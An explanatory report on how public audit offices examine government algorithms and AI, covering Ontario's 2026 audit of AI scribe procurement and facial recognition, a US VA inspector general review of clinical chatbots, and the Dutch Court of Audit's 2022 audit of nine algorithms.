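# What public auditors have found when they audit AI systems in government use

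## What public auditors do and how they differ from those who approve a system

Governments use computer systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, to calculate payments, to verify identities and to draft medical notes. Officials normally approve such a system before it goes into use. Public auditors are outsiders with a legal right to inspect a public body, and they examine systems after officials have approved them. In recent years, they have examined a number of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

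An audit office is an independent public body that examines government spending and performance and reports to a legislature or council. Most countries have a national one, such as Britain's National Audit Office or the Netherlands Court of Audit, and many provinces and cities have their own. The national offices belong to the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which writes their common standards. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes an audit as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions "conform to established criteria". In a financial audit, auditors check whether the accounts are right, and in a compliance audit, whether a body followed the rules. In a performance audit, they examine whether a programme achieves what it should at a reasonable cost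 and, if it falls short, why. Audit offices have mostly examined algorithms through performance audits.

### Whom auditors answer to and what they can demand

The law usually ties a public audit office to the legislature, because an auditor who depended on a ministry for a job or a budget would have reason to go easy on it. The Government of Ontario's *Auditor General Act* (1990) makes the head of the Canadian province's audit office, the Auditor General, an officer of the Legislative Assembly. A panel with one member from each recognised party normally has to agree unanimously on the candidate. The Auditor General serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only for cause, by a two-thirds vote of the Assembly. The Auditor General reports to the Speaker, who must present the report to the members, and a committee on public accounts can then review it. The office published an audit of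 the provincial government's use of AI in May 2026, and the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) shows a closed briefing on it on the committee's agenda within two weeks.

The same act gives the Auditor General free access to any accounts, files, electronic records and other property "belonging to or used by" a ministry that the Auditor General believes the work requires. The words "used by" matter for software because ministries license much of what they run. The Auditor General may also question any person on oath and station staff inside a ministry. But a ministry can only hand over what it has. In a 2021 speech as Vice-President of the Netherlands Court of Audit, Ewout Irrgang listed outside suppliers among the risks of government algorithms because their systems and data sets are harder to monitor and control.

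In Britain, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, decides what to examine and how to report it to Parliament, and has rights of access to documents and staff. Under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the Comptroller may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department uses its resources, but may not question the merits of its policy objectives. An auditor can therefore report that a fraud model picks out the wrong people, but not that the state should care less about fraud. In *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), the National Audit Office defends the restriction as a protection against political influence, and adds that it does examine how departments make policy. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) draws a similar line for audit offices everywhere, and acknowledges that no audit office then met all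 of its provisions on independence.

### Other bodies that examine government systems

An inspectorate checks whether organisations in one sector, such as schools, health care or social insurance, follow that sector's rules. It usually belongs to the executive branch, often under a ministry, but has some freedom in how it works.

Inspectors general, a largely American institution, are closer to audit offices in method. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* describes them as officials intended to be independent and nonpartisan, whose offices conduct audits and investigations and make recommendations. The main difference is that a federal inspector general works inside the agency under examination and reports to its head as well as to Congress. Some American cities also have inspectors general.

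An ombudsman typically starts from a complaint by someone who feels the government has treated them unfairly, although many can also open an investigation without one. Ombudsmen often answer to the legislature too, and Ontario's ombudsman reports to the Speaker every year under the Government of Ontario's *Ombudsman Act* (1990). When they examine an algorithm, they start with the person it affects, whereas an audit office tends to start with the programme and its budget.

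A data protection authority enforces privacy law. It checks whether a public body is processing people's data lawfully, and in the European Union it can order the processing to stop. It considers how well a model finds fraud only indirectly, for instance when judging whether the intrusion into people's privacy is proportionate.

A hired consultant works for a client, and the contract sets what the consultant examines, what they can access and who can read the result. The work can still be good, and specialists may run better technical tests than an audit office could alone, which is why audit offices hire them. INTOSAI allows this if the auditors check the experts' competence and independence, and the audit office remains solely responsible for the report.

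### A performance audit from start to finish

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) contains every step of the audit process except the final follow-up, which the office leaves to a later report. One of the systems it covers checks identity by facial recognition. Residents who want to use online government services will take a live video of themselves, and the software will decide whether the face is real and matches.

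Auditors begin with an objective, which limits what they can conclude. In Ontario, the objective was to assess whether the ministry in charge of government technology had effective processes for setting an AI strategy, choosing secure tools and preparing its workforce. Auditors with that objective can judge the ministry's processes, but they will not produce an error rate for the software.

The auditors next set criteria, the benchmarks they will use to judge what they find. The Ontario office drew up nine from legislation, policies, studies and good practice elsewhere. The ministry's senior managers acknowledged the criteria as suitable, which makes it awkward for a ministry to dispute them after seeing the results. The office judged facial recognition against the government's own AI Directive, which requires ministries to use systems trained and tested on representative data.

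Then the auditors collect evidence. INTOSAI's list of methods includes inspecting records, observing work, asking questions, redoing calculations, and reperformance, in which auditors repeat a procedure themselves. With an algorithm, reperformance can mean running the model again on the same data, and audit offices have written separate guidance on doing this for machine learning. The Ontario auditors worked mainly from interviews, documents, usage statistics and tests of whether AI projects complied with the directive. For the facial recognition system, they studied two test reports from the supplier, dated November 2022 and February 2023. The ministry's management confirmed in writing that it had provided everything it knew of that could significantly affect the findings.

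An audit finding compares the condition the auditors discovered with the criterion, then traces cause and effect. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), a manual for working auditors, follows that order. In the facial recognition case, the criterion was representative testing. The condition was that the supplier had tested the system in 2022 on 214 people, a group its own report called "too small", and that the 2023 test of whether the software could detect a fake face covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged these limits and had no plan for better tests. The effect, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, is that some groups may face more rejections or delays. The auditors inferred this effect from the limited testing. They did not measure rejection rates, and the system had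 not yet launched to the public when they wrote up the finding.

Auditors then make recommendations, and the audited body replies. The auditors recommended that the ministry ensure that suppliers test on a sufficient sample of Ontario's population. The ministry agreed, and replied that it was introducing the service in phases, with tests on diverse users and an in-person alternative. Audited bodies do not always agree. In the same report, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, rejected part of a recommendation about how it scores bids. *The Lima Declaration* (1977), INTOSAI's founding statement on government auditing, states that audited bodies must comment on findings within a set period and state what they have done about them. Some audit offices are courts and can issue binding judgments, but the rest can only make recommendations and rely on publicity and questions from legislators.

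The final step is follow-up, when the auditors return to see what has changed. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario printed the ministry's account of its improvements but warned that it had not verified them and would do so in a report two years later. Until then, the public has only the ministry's account. The office regularly publishes such progress reports two and five years after an audit.

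### What "reasonable assurance" means

Auditors attach a level of confidence to their conclusions. The Ontario office stated that it had obtained "a reasonable level of assurance", which INTOSAI defines as high but not absolute. This means the auditors have done enough work to state outright that the subject does or does not meet the criteria in all important respects. With limited assurance, they do less work and conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a breach. If they cannot get the evidence they need and the gap is serious enough, they can decline to give an opinion. INTOSAI sets no percentage for reasonable or limited assurance and leaves the matter to professional judgement.

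Reasonable assurance covers only the conclusion that the auditors set out to reach, measured against the criteria they chose. Ontario's report gives reasonable assurance that the ministry's processes were not consistently effective, but it gives no assurance about how often the facial recognition software will wrongly reject the right person.

Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the responsible body measures itself and the auditor checks the result, as with a company's accounts. Performance audits are normally direct engagements, in which the auditors choose the subject and measure it themselves.

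### Approval before use

Prior approval is any check a system must pass before use. It may be an impact assessment, in which officials try to foresee how the system could affect privacy, security or particular groups of people; procurement scoring, in which the buyer awards points to competing bids; or sign-off by a committee. Many systems go through more than one of these checks. In Ontario, the ministry that wants an AI system completes a workbook on the system's risks and expected benefits, a steering committee reviews and endorses the project, and a council of technology executives approves it. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that the government had not yet settled roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after endorsement.

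Approvers depend heavily on documents from people who want the project to go ahead. The sponsoring ministry writes the assessment, and the supplier, who knows the product best, often holds the only test results. Some buyers accept self-attestation, a supplier's own statement that it meets a requirement, without asking for evidence. Better rules do not help much if nobody enforces them. Ontario's directive already called for representative testing when the auditors examined the facial recognition system, and the supplier's reports showed weaknesses.

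Approval has a great advantage over audit because it can stop a system before it harms anyone. At Lima in 1977, INTOSAI compared the two as "pre-audit" and "post-audit". Pre-audit, a check by the audit office beforehand, can prevent damage, but it creates a great deal of work and blurs responsibility. If auditors had approved a fraud model that later failed, the ministry could point to their approval, and the auditors would be judging their own decision. INTOSAI therefore left pre-audit to each country's discretion and made post-audit an indispensable task of every audit office, so auditors often arrive after the damage is done.

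### Hit rates

Approvers and auditors may also look at different numbers for the same system. Take an invented case. An agency receives 10,000 claims, each from a different person, and 200 are fraudulent. It uses a risk-scoring model, which ranks claims by their estimated likelihood of fraud, and the model flags 500. Of those, 100 are fraudulent. The hit rate, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be what the system flagged them as:

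100 ÷ 500 = 20%

Random selection would have a hit rate of 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%, so the model's hit rate is ten times as high. It also flags 400 honest claimants and misses half of the fraud.

A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 95% accurate, because it sorts 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly by flagging 100 frauds and leaving 9,400 honest claims alone. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

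Whether a 20% hit rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the 400 people flagged wrongly. If the agency only asks them for one more payslip, the inconvenience to each is small. If it stops their payments while it investigates, some of them will miss the rent. The agency learns the hit rate only after investigators have finished with the flagged claims, and it can estimate the 200 missed cases only by also checking a random sample of the claims the model didn't flag. Before launch, an approver has at best an estimate from old cases. An auditor who comes two years later may have the real figures, provided the agency kept them.

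### Why simple rule-based systems count

Many of the systems that auditors have examined are rule-based, meaning that they follow instructions people wrote, such as a formula that calculates a payment from income and household size. They do not use machine learning, in which a model derives patterns from past data. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes most of the algorithms behind Dutch government decisions about citizens and businesses as relatively simple.

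Even simple algorithms can do harm. Irrgang gave the example of a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, that calculates the amount and duration of a benefit. The Dutch auditors found fully automated decisions only among algorithms for simple administrative tasks, while officials still played a prominent part where complex algorithms were used. A mistake in a simple rule can therefore affect thousands of people without an official reviewing the decisions. Rule-based and learned systems go through much the same approvals, but an auditor can compare a written rule with the law line by line, whereas a learned model's faults show mainly in its results.

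## Medical note-takers approved in Ontario

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. Since April 2025, doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists in Ontario have been able to buy one from suppliers approved by Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency. The auditors counted 20 approved suppliers. The Ministry of Health pays part of the programme's cost, but clinics can still buy a scribe elsewhere or type their own notes.

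Supply Ontario told clinicians in *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (February 2026) that the list offered a "safe, secure, and vetted tool". Three months later, the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario described the vetting. The auditors read the purchase files, including the suppliers' bids and the evaluators' comments on test notes, but did not try out the scribes or observe them in clinics. They therefore reported only scribe errors that the province's own evaluators had noted during the purchase.

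### The purchase and the test

Supply Ontario designed the purchase in consultation with the Ministry of Health, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors adopt digital tools. Suppliers first attested that their own products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored the suppliers that had done so on 51 requirements, worth up to 530 points in total. A supplier needed 371 points, or 70%, to get on the list.

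One of the 51 requirements tested whether the notes were accurate. Supply Ontario sent every supplier the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. The suppliers ran the recordings through their software offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note summarized the conversation accurately and completely.

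Because suppliers did not have to demonstrate their scribes live, the auditors found that a supplier could have run a recording several times and submitted the best note, or corrected a bad one. They did not report that any supplier had done so. Either would have made the scribe look better than it was.

Even so, all 20 approved products made errors:

- Nine (45%) produced hallucinations, meaning content that a generative AI system makes up with no basis in its input. Some notes referred the patient for therapy or ordered blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned.
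- Twelve (60%) recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen (85%) missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those did so in both.

One of the invented statements was "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings discussed masses. The next doctor to read that note could conclude that someone had checked for them.

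The percentages are shares of products, so the finding that nine of 20 scribes invented something does not mean that 45% of their notes contain inventions. Two recordings are also too few to show how often any one scribe makes errors.

### How a supplier could pass without accurate notes

Accuracy was worth so few points that the evaluators' findings had little effect on who got approved. The table combines the audit's separate security figures for general controls, outside reports and risk assessments.

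| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
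| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score at this stage. Suppose a supplier got nothing for security, accuracy or bias controls and full marks for everything else:

530 − 93 − 20 − 10 = 407

That is 36 points more than it needed. This is an extreme case, and the auditors did not report that any approved supplier had such a score. But a supplier with the average total of 405 would also have passed if the evaluators had given it zero for accuracy instead of 12, since its total would have dropped only to 393.

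Presence in Ontario was worth 159 of the 530 points, almost eight times as many as accurate notes, though a province may have good reasons to favour local companies. It covered the location of a supplier's headquarters, its ownership, its local partnerships and its experience in the province. A supplier with none of these could score at most 371 points, exactly the pass mark, so it needed full marks on everything else to pass. Accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes was also worth more than twice as many points as accuracy.

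The auditors recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, and setting minimum scores for each. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave these matters enough weight. That argument is weak because the mandatory stage relied on suppliers' unverified statements. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, which may do more good than new weights. For example, a minimum of 15 out of 20 for accuracy would have excluded any supplier with the average score of 12.

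### Missing security papers

A scribe records what patients tell their doctors in confidence, so the bidders also had to supply evidence of their security or say when they could provide it. This evidence could include a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor describes how well a company's data controls work in practice, or an ISO 27001 certificate, which an outside body issues to companies that meet the international standard for managing information security. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted neither of these nor a comparable certificate. Five submitted neither a privacy impact assessment nor a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use.

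The bidding rules accepted a timeline in place of a document, so a missing report did not automatically disqualify a supplier. All the suppliers had declared that they kept the necessary documents. When a supplier submitted a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered AI risks. They also took the suppliers' word that patient data would stay in Canada.

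The auditors described a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. A transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The tool was not approved, and the list of approved tools did not yet exist. The case therefore supports both having a list and checking the tools on it. Supply Ontario has since told the auditors that all its current scribe contracts require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report.

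### Bias, and an identity check tested on 214 people

An AI scribe may get medical details wrong when a patient or doctor has an unfamiliar accent. Supply Ontario asked bidders to describe how they controlled for bias but did not ask for test results, which it has agreed to require in future.

The ministry in charge of the government's facial recognition system, the Document Verification Service from the payments company Interac, did have test results, but the supplier's 2022 test covered only 214 people. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 11 members in a sample that size, too few to reveal anything but a gross failure.

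The ministry also had no plan to monitor the system for bias after launch, and it could not easily find out why the system had wrongly rejected someone. The province's AI Directive tells ministries to choose products that can show how they reach a result or how certain that result is, but the ministry had bought a proprietary product that did neither clearly. A wrong rejection could later hinder a person's access to social assistance and health programmes, because the government expects people to use the service to reach them.

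The phased launch and more diverse tests in the ministry's reply are suited to the problem. The ministry also wrote that it now relies less on suppliers' tests because it grounds its AI systems in approved data sources. Grounding is a sensible precaution for a chatbot that answers questions from government documents, but it doesn't show whether a camera recognises older faces as reliably as younger ones.

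### The province's reply and the critics

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the findings the day they came out. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, a Canadian Press story, he says the hallucinations arose only in testing, the software was not yet in operational use, and doctors using AI scribes today save five to seven hours a week. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, responded that her own doctor had recently used one during her appointment and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

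The errors came from tests, as Crawford said, but Supply Ontario went on to approve the products that made them, and the auditors reported no retest before approval. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* also reported his other argument, that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescriptions.

Others objected that the tests were out of date. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the auditors had judged a 2024 purchase and had not assessed current use. He argued that newer systems are better and that every serious user assumes a clinician will review the notes. He said that 28% of Canadian physicians use scribes, and warned that without a formal programme physicians would turn to unmanaged consumer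 tools. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped to develop a scribe, made a similar point about old models.

Today's scribes very likely make fewer mistakes than those of 2024, although neither Falk nor Li cited a retest of the 20 approved products. The criticism is a reason not to quote the audit as a measure of how well scribes work now. It does not weaken the finding about the purchase, because a buyer who gives accuracy 4% of the points will not reliably pick the better products in any year.

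Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, Ontario family doctors who use scribes themselves, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the most significant finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on unverified claims from suppliers, and that headlines about hallucinations missed this. Doctors had chosen products from the list because they had been assured that these met provincial requirements.

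### What doctors gain and what they have to catch

Both the minister and the critics rely on human review, in which a person checks a system's output before it takes effect. OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to check the notes, but the scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had. The auditors recommended requiring this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to look into whether it was feasible for future purchases. A confirmation button would at least make the duty explicit, though a doctor could click it without reading the notes.

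Doctors who read the notes find mistakes. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe had written Iraq instead of Iran in one patient's notes, and had recorded that another patient, who had two alcoholic drinks a week, did not drink. He corrected both errors and considers the tool highly accurate overall. Some doctors repeat key details aloud or spell out drug names so the software gets them right. Omissions are probably harder to catch than wrong words because the doctor has to remember what was left out. Missing mental-health details were the most common fault in Ontario's tests.

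Doctors also benefit from the scribes. Haque gets home half an hour earlier and can look at his patients instead of his laptop. Glauser cites an American study of 263 physicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. In another, at five academic medical centres, using a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care. That is 80 minutes over 40 hours of appointments, well short of the minister's five to seven hours, although Ontario's family practices may differ from American teaching hospitals.

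The largest source of Canadian evidence is a national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, which offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free scribe licence for a year. Canada Health Infoway (2026) released six-month results in June. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of a meeting where Infoway presented the programme, reports that roughly 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation found the tool valuable and about three-quarters said it saved them time. Of those, around half spent the time on other administrative or clinical tasks, and about a fifth used it to see or take on more patients. All of these figures are self-reported by clinicians, and none measures whether the notes were accurate.

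Doctors should ask patients for consent before using a scribe, but saying no is not always easy. A participant at the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who had refused to see a patient because the patient did not want a scribe. Bolu Ogunyemi, the president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that about one in 20 patients at his clinic declines.

### Why an absence of harm reports proves little

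*Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a web page by the law firm Gluckstein Lawyers, reports that Ontario officials have said they know of no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians in the province who use scribes. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would recognise and report such a case. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, looked into this question there.

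Inspectors working on the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) searched the system in which VA staff record medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. They found no mention of AI, but the reporting form had no category for it. The VA's patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025 without getting a decision. Staff tend to file incidents under what happened to the patient, and the VA could not tell which medical records AI had helped to write. If a chatbot had put the wrong drug in a note, the report might have described only a medication error.

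The inspectors were mainly concerned with two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff paste clinical information into them with a prompt, such as a request to turn a transcript into a note. The inspectors found 135 prompts on an internal site where staff shared them. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The VA was also piloting a purpose-built scribe that did much the same job. It had classed the scribe as "high-impact", and federal rules require such systems to have testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and extra human oversight. It had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, so none of these safeguards applied to them.

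VA leaders told the inspectors that using the chatbots was like using a search engine, and that the user was responsible for the result. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot composes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. One leader also cited federal guidance to cut bureaucracy and delegate risk management to the lowest reasonable level. The inspectors pointed out that the same guidance requires precautions in proportion to the risk.

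Like the Ontario auditors, the inspectors did not test the software. They relied on interviews and documents, and used Copilot Chat to help review them, checking its output against the originals. For error rates, they used a published study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation. The study rated 44% of those hallucinations as major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Ontario's two recordings could not provide a rate like this, but the study was a research experiment and did not measure errors in the VA's own clinics.

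The VA Office of Inspector General sent the VA an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and published it in January, five months before the full review. In response, VA leaders gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre began work on adding AI to the reporting form. The VA accepted two of the final recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, to define the clinical uses of chatbots it permits. It aims to carry out all three by April 2027.

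The Ontario auditors found a similar gap between approved and actual use in the civil service. The government had approved only one generative AI site for its staff, Copilot Chat, which accounted for 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025. In the same months, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI-related websites, and Microsoft's security software scored 244 of them at five or less out of ten. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had taken the government's optional course on using AI responsibly. Crawford told reporters that Copilot was the product public servants used. The ministry has since reported that it has blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot has about 23,000 users a month.

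### Ontario since May

Spence presented the audit to a C.D. Howe Institute working group on 23 June 2026. The participants, many of them from drug companies, insurers and industry associations, generally thought that investing too little in health AI was a greater risk than using it more widely, provided that safeguards kept pace. They also heard that the national scribe programme, which had drawn on Ontario's early work, had included live demonstrations when it tested suppliers. Supply Ontario agreed with the auditors' recommendation to make such demonstrations mandatory, but wrote in its reply only that it "will consider" them.

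Journalists found a problem that the auditors did not report. In *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, Vescera (2026) reported that the website of one approved product, ADGScribe, carried testimonials from doctors who do not appear to exist. In a version of the story for the Ontario broadcaster TVO, *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*, Giancola and Vescera stressed that the province had still approved the tool. A buyer who depends on suppliers' statements has reason to care whether a supplier's public claims are true, although the testimonials are not evidence of how well the software works.

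Some critics now want patients to refuse scribes. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, published on 4 December, that review by a clinician does not guarantee accuracy. The auditors will not report until 2028 on whether Supply Ontario has kept its promises. By then, the agency may have made a much larger purchase, an electronic medical record system for primary care across the province. Raza and Spithoff want the agency to verify suppliers' claims independently before bidding begins.

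## Nine Dutch government algorithms and the audits that followed

The Ontario auditors studied how a government had bought its AI systems. In the Netherlands, the national audit office has examined algorithms that agencies already use. It asks every agency the same questions, so the answers can be compared between agencies and over the years.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published the list in January 2021 as an audit framework. The government had no basic requirements of its own for algorithms, so the auditors developed some with experts from inside and outside government and used them to analyse three algorithms. The auditors define an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer carries out automatically, so the framework covers a formula for housing benefit as well as a model that learns from data.

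### The questions and the rating

The framework has four themes. Under governance and accountability, the auditors ask whether the organisation has defined the algorithm's purpose, divided responsibilities, recorded its agreements with suppliers and monitored the results. Model and data is the longest theme, with 24 questions, including whether the data are representative and whether the model treats some groups worse than others. The auditors also ask whether anyone compares the algorithm's inputs with its outputs, so that no applicant drops out of the process unnoticed.

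The privacy questions come mostly from European data protection law. One is whether the organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment. The law requires this written analysis of privacy risks for risky uses of personal data. The fourth theme is IT general controls, the basic safeguards on who can access, change and restore a computer system.

The auditors assess ethics through questions from the four themes, with no separate set of ethics questions. They link these questions to four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency. For example, the question about unequal treatment of groups counts towards fairness, and the questions about access rights count towards preventing harm. An agency therefore has to point to a safeguard, not just state good intentions, to satisfy the ethical part.

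The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", 2022) describes how auditors turn an audited body's answers into ratings. For each risk, the body explains what it does to limit that risk and provides supporting documents. At least two auditors then rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the whole team discusses the ratings. The body can comment and send more documents before the auditors finalise the ratings.

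Next, the auditors rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard means a high rating by default, but they can lower it if the context or another measure makes up for the weakness. For example, they could reasonably choose medium if an agency has no formal procedure for withdrawing access rights but only two people have ever had access.

An algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on even one element that the auditors consider important. Good marks elsewhere do not compensate. In Ontario, by contrast, a supplier of medical note-taking software could make up for inaccurate notes with points for a local head office. The drawback of the Dutch rule is that a "fail" may mean one serious gap or many.

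The verdict also depends on what an organisation can prove. The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what they saw during the interviews. They rated how well each organisation controlled its risks. Although they could inspect most of the models, they did not measure how often an algorithm got a case wrong.

### Nine algorithms chosen for their risk

For the 2022 audit, the auditors looked for algorithms that had a large impact on people or businesses and that they thought were most likely to be used improperly. Their reasons for concern included a warning from Rotterdam's audit office about biased outcomes in the city's search for welfare fraud. They also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques. The auditors acknowledged that, because they had looked for high-risk algorithms, their results can't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

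The auditors left out algorithms that were still in a pilot phase or that agencies had stopped using. The sample therefore excludes the most notorious Dutch case, a model that the benefits department used to select applications for checks and shut down in 2020.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
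| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches names and addresses to traffic offences recorded by number plate | Data exchange | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checks on social assistance | Data exchange | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Simple risk model | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
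| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for the state pension | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches whether a foreign national is already registered | Search function | Failed on several counts |
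| National Office for Identity Data | Helps judge the quality of photos for identity documents | Image recognition | Failed on several counts |
| Police | Forecasts where and when the risk of incidents is high | Learning algorithm | Failed on several counts |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. Both complex ones failed, although two cases are too few to support a rule. Automation does not explain the results either, since the driver testing office's algorithm passed even though it can approve people without an official.

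The owners of the three algorithms that passed could all show the auditors working safeguards. The Central Judicial Collection Agency depends on another agency, the vehicle registry, for the addresses where it sends fines. It had a written agreement with the registry on service quality and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. The Algemene Rekenkamer took the three passes as evidence that a government can use algorithms responsibly.

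### A photo checker that its owner could not check

The National Office for Identity Data uses image recognition to help judge whether a photo is good enough for a passport or identity card. It had outsourced the software's development and management to a supplier under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office could not verify that the algorithm still worked as intended. It did not know which features of a photo the software took into account, and the auditors called the algorithm a black box.

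This left open whether the software rejected photos of some groups more often than others. The auditors raised that possibility for people of certain nationalities but had no figures to confirm or dismiss it. The office had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment.

Image recognition is harder to explain than a decision tree, but the contract probably limited what the office could learn about the system more than the technology did. An owner that does not know how a system works can still test it, for example by submitting photos of people from different groups and comparing how many the software rejects. The owner needs the right to run such tests, or at least to see the supplier's results. Ontario's ministry similarly could not easily explain wrong rejections by its proprietary facial recognition system.

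The Directorate-General for Migration had also outsourced its algorithm, a far simpler one that searches for earlier registrations of the same person. The auditors again found no written arrangements for control and accountability. Neither organisation knew whether its supplier was keeping the risks under control, and in some cases the auditors received no information about the supplier's IT safeguards. Dutch ministers and agencies remain responsible for an algorithm after they outsource it, so both organisations were answerable for software they had no means of checking.

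The auditors had warned in 2021 that the government could become dependent on suppliers. Their first recommendation in 2022 repeated their earlier advice that the government should put agreements about the algorithm into the purchase contract and continuously monitor whether the supplier keeps them.

### Crime forecasts and the data behind them

The police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) uses records of past crime to calculate where and when incidents are likely. Such records partly reflect where officers have looked. If drug dealing were equally common in two neighbourhoods but officers patrolled the first three times as often, they might record 30 offences there and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate the first neighbourhood as three times as risky. If the police then assigned patrols based on this forecast, the next year's records would seem to confirm it.

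The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the police did not check whether this had happened with CAS. The audit did not establish that it had. Most of the nine organisations ran no such checks, and they did not routinely have the expertise to do so. The auditors therefore could not rule out that some of the algorithms disadvantaged particular groups, and the organisations had no basis for saying that their algorithms were fair.

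The police had collected data on nationality, which the auditors considered unnecessary for the system, but had not used it in the calculations. Leaving nationality out does not remove the distortion in the example above, which comes from where the police patrol. The police had also not assessed the system's effects on privacy.

The following month, the justice minister defended CAS in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament. She argued that the system limits the reinforcement of any police bias because it relies on information that police actions do not determine. She said CAS helps to prevent offences including burglary, vandalism and drug dealing. Her argument is fairly strong for burglary, which victims usually report, but weaker for drug dealing, which often comes to light only because officers look for it. A check on the outcomes would have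 shown how much this weakness matters.

Critics also objected that the audit had measured the police against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation when it should have used the Dutch Police Data Act. In September 2022, two members of parliament asked the Ministry of Justice and Security what the auditors would have concluded differently under that act. The choice of law could affect the privacy findings, but it has little bearing on whether the police should check their forecasts for bias or control who can alter the software.

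### Who can change the rules

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, the benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank failed mainly because of their IT controls. They could not adequately show that only the right employees could access the algorithm and its data, or change the algorithm. The other three organisations that failed had this problem and others.

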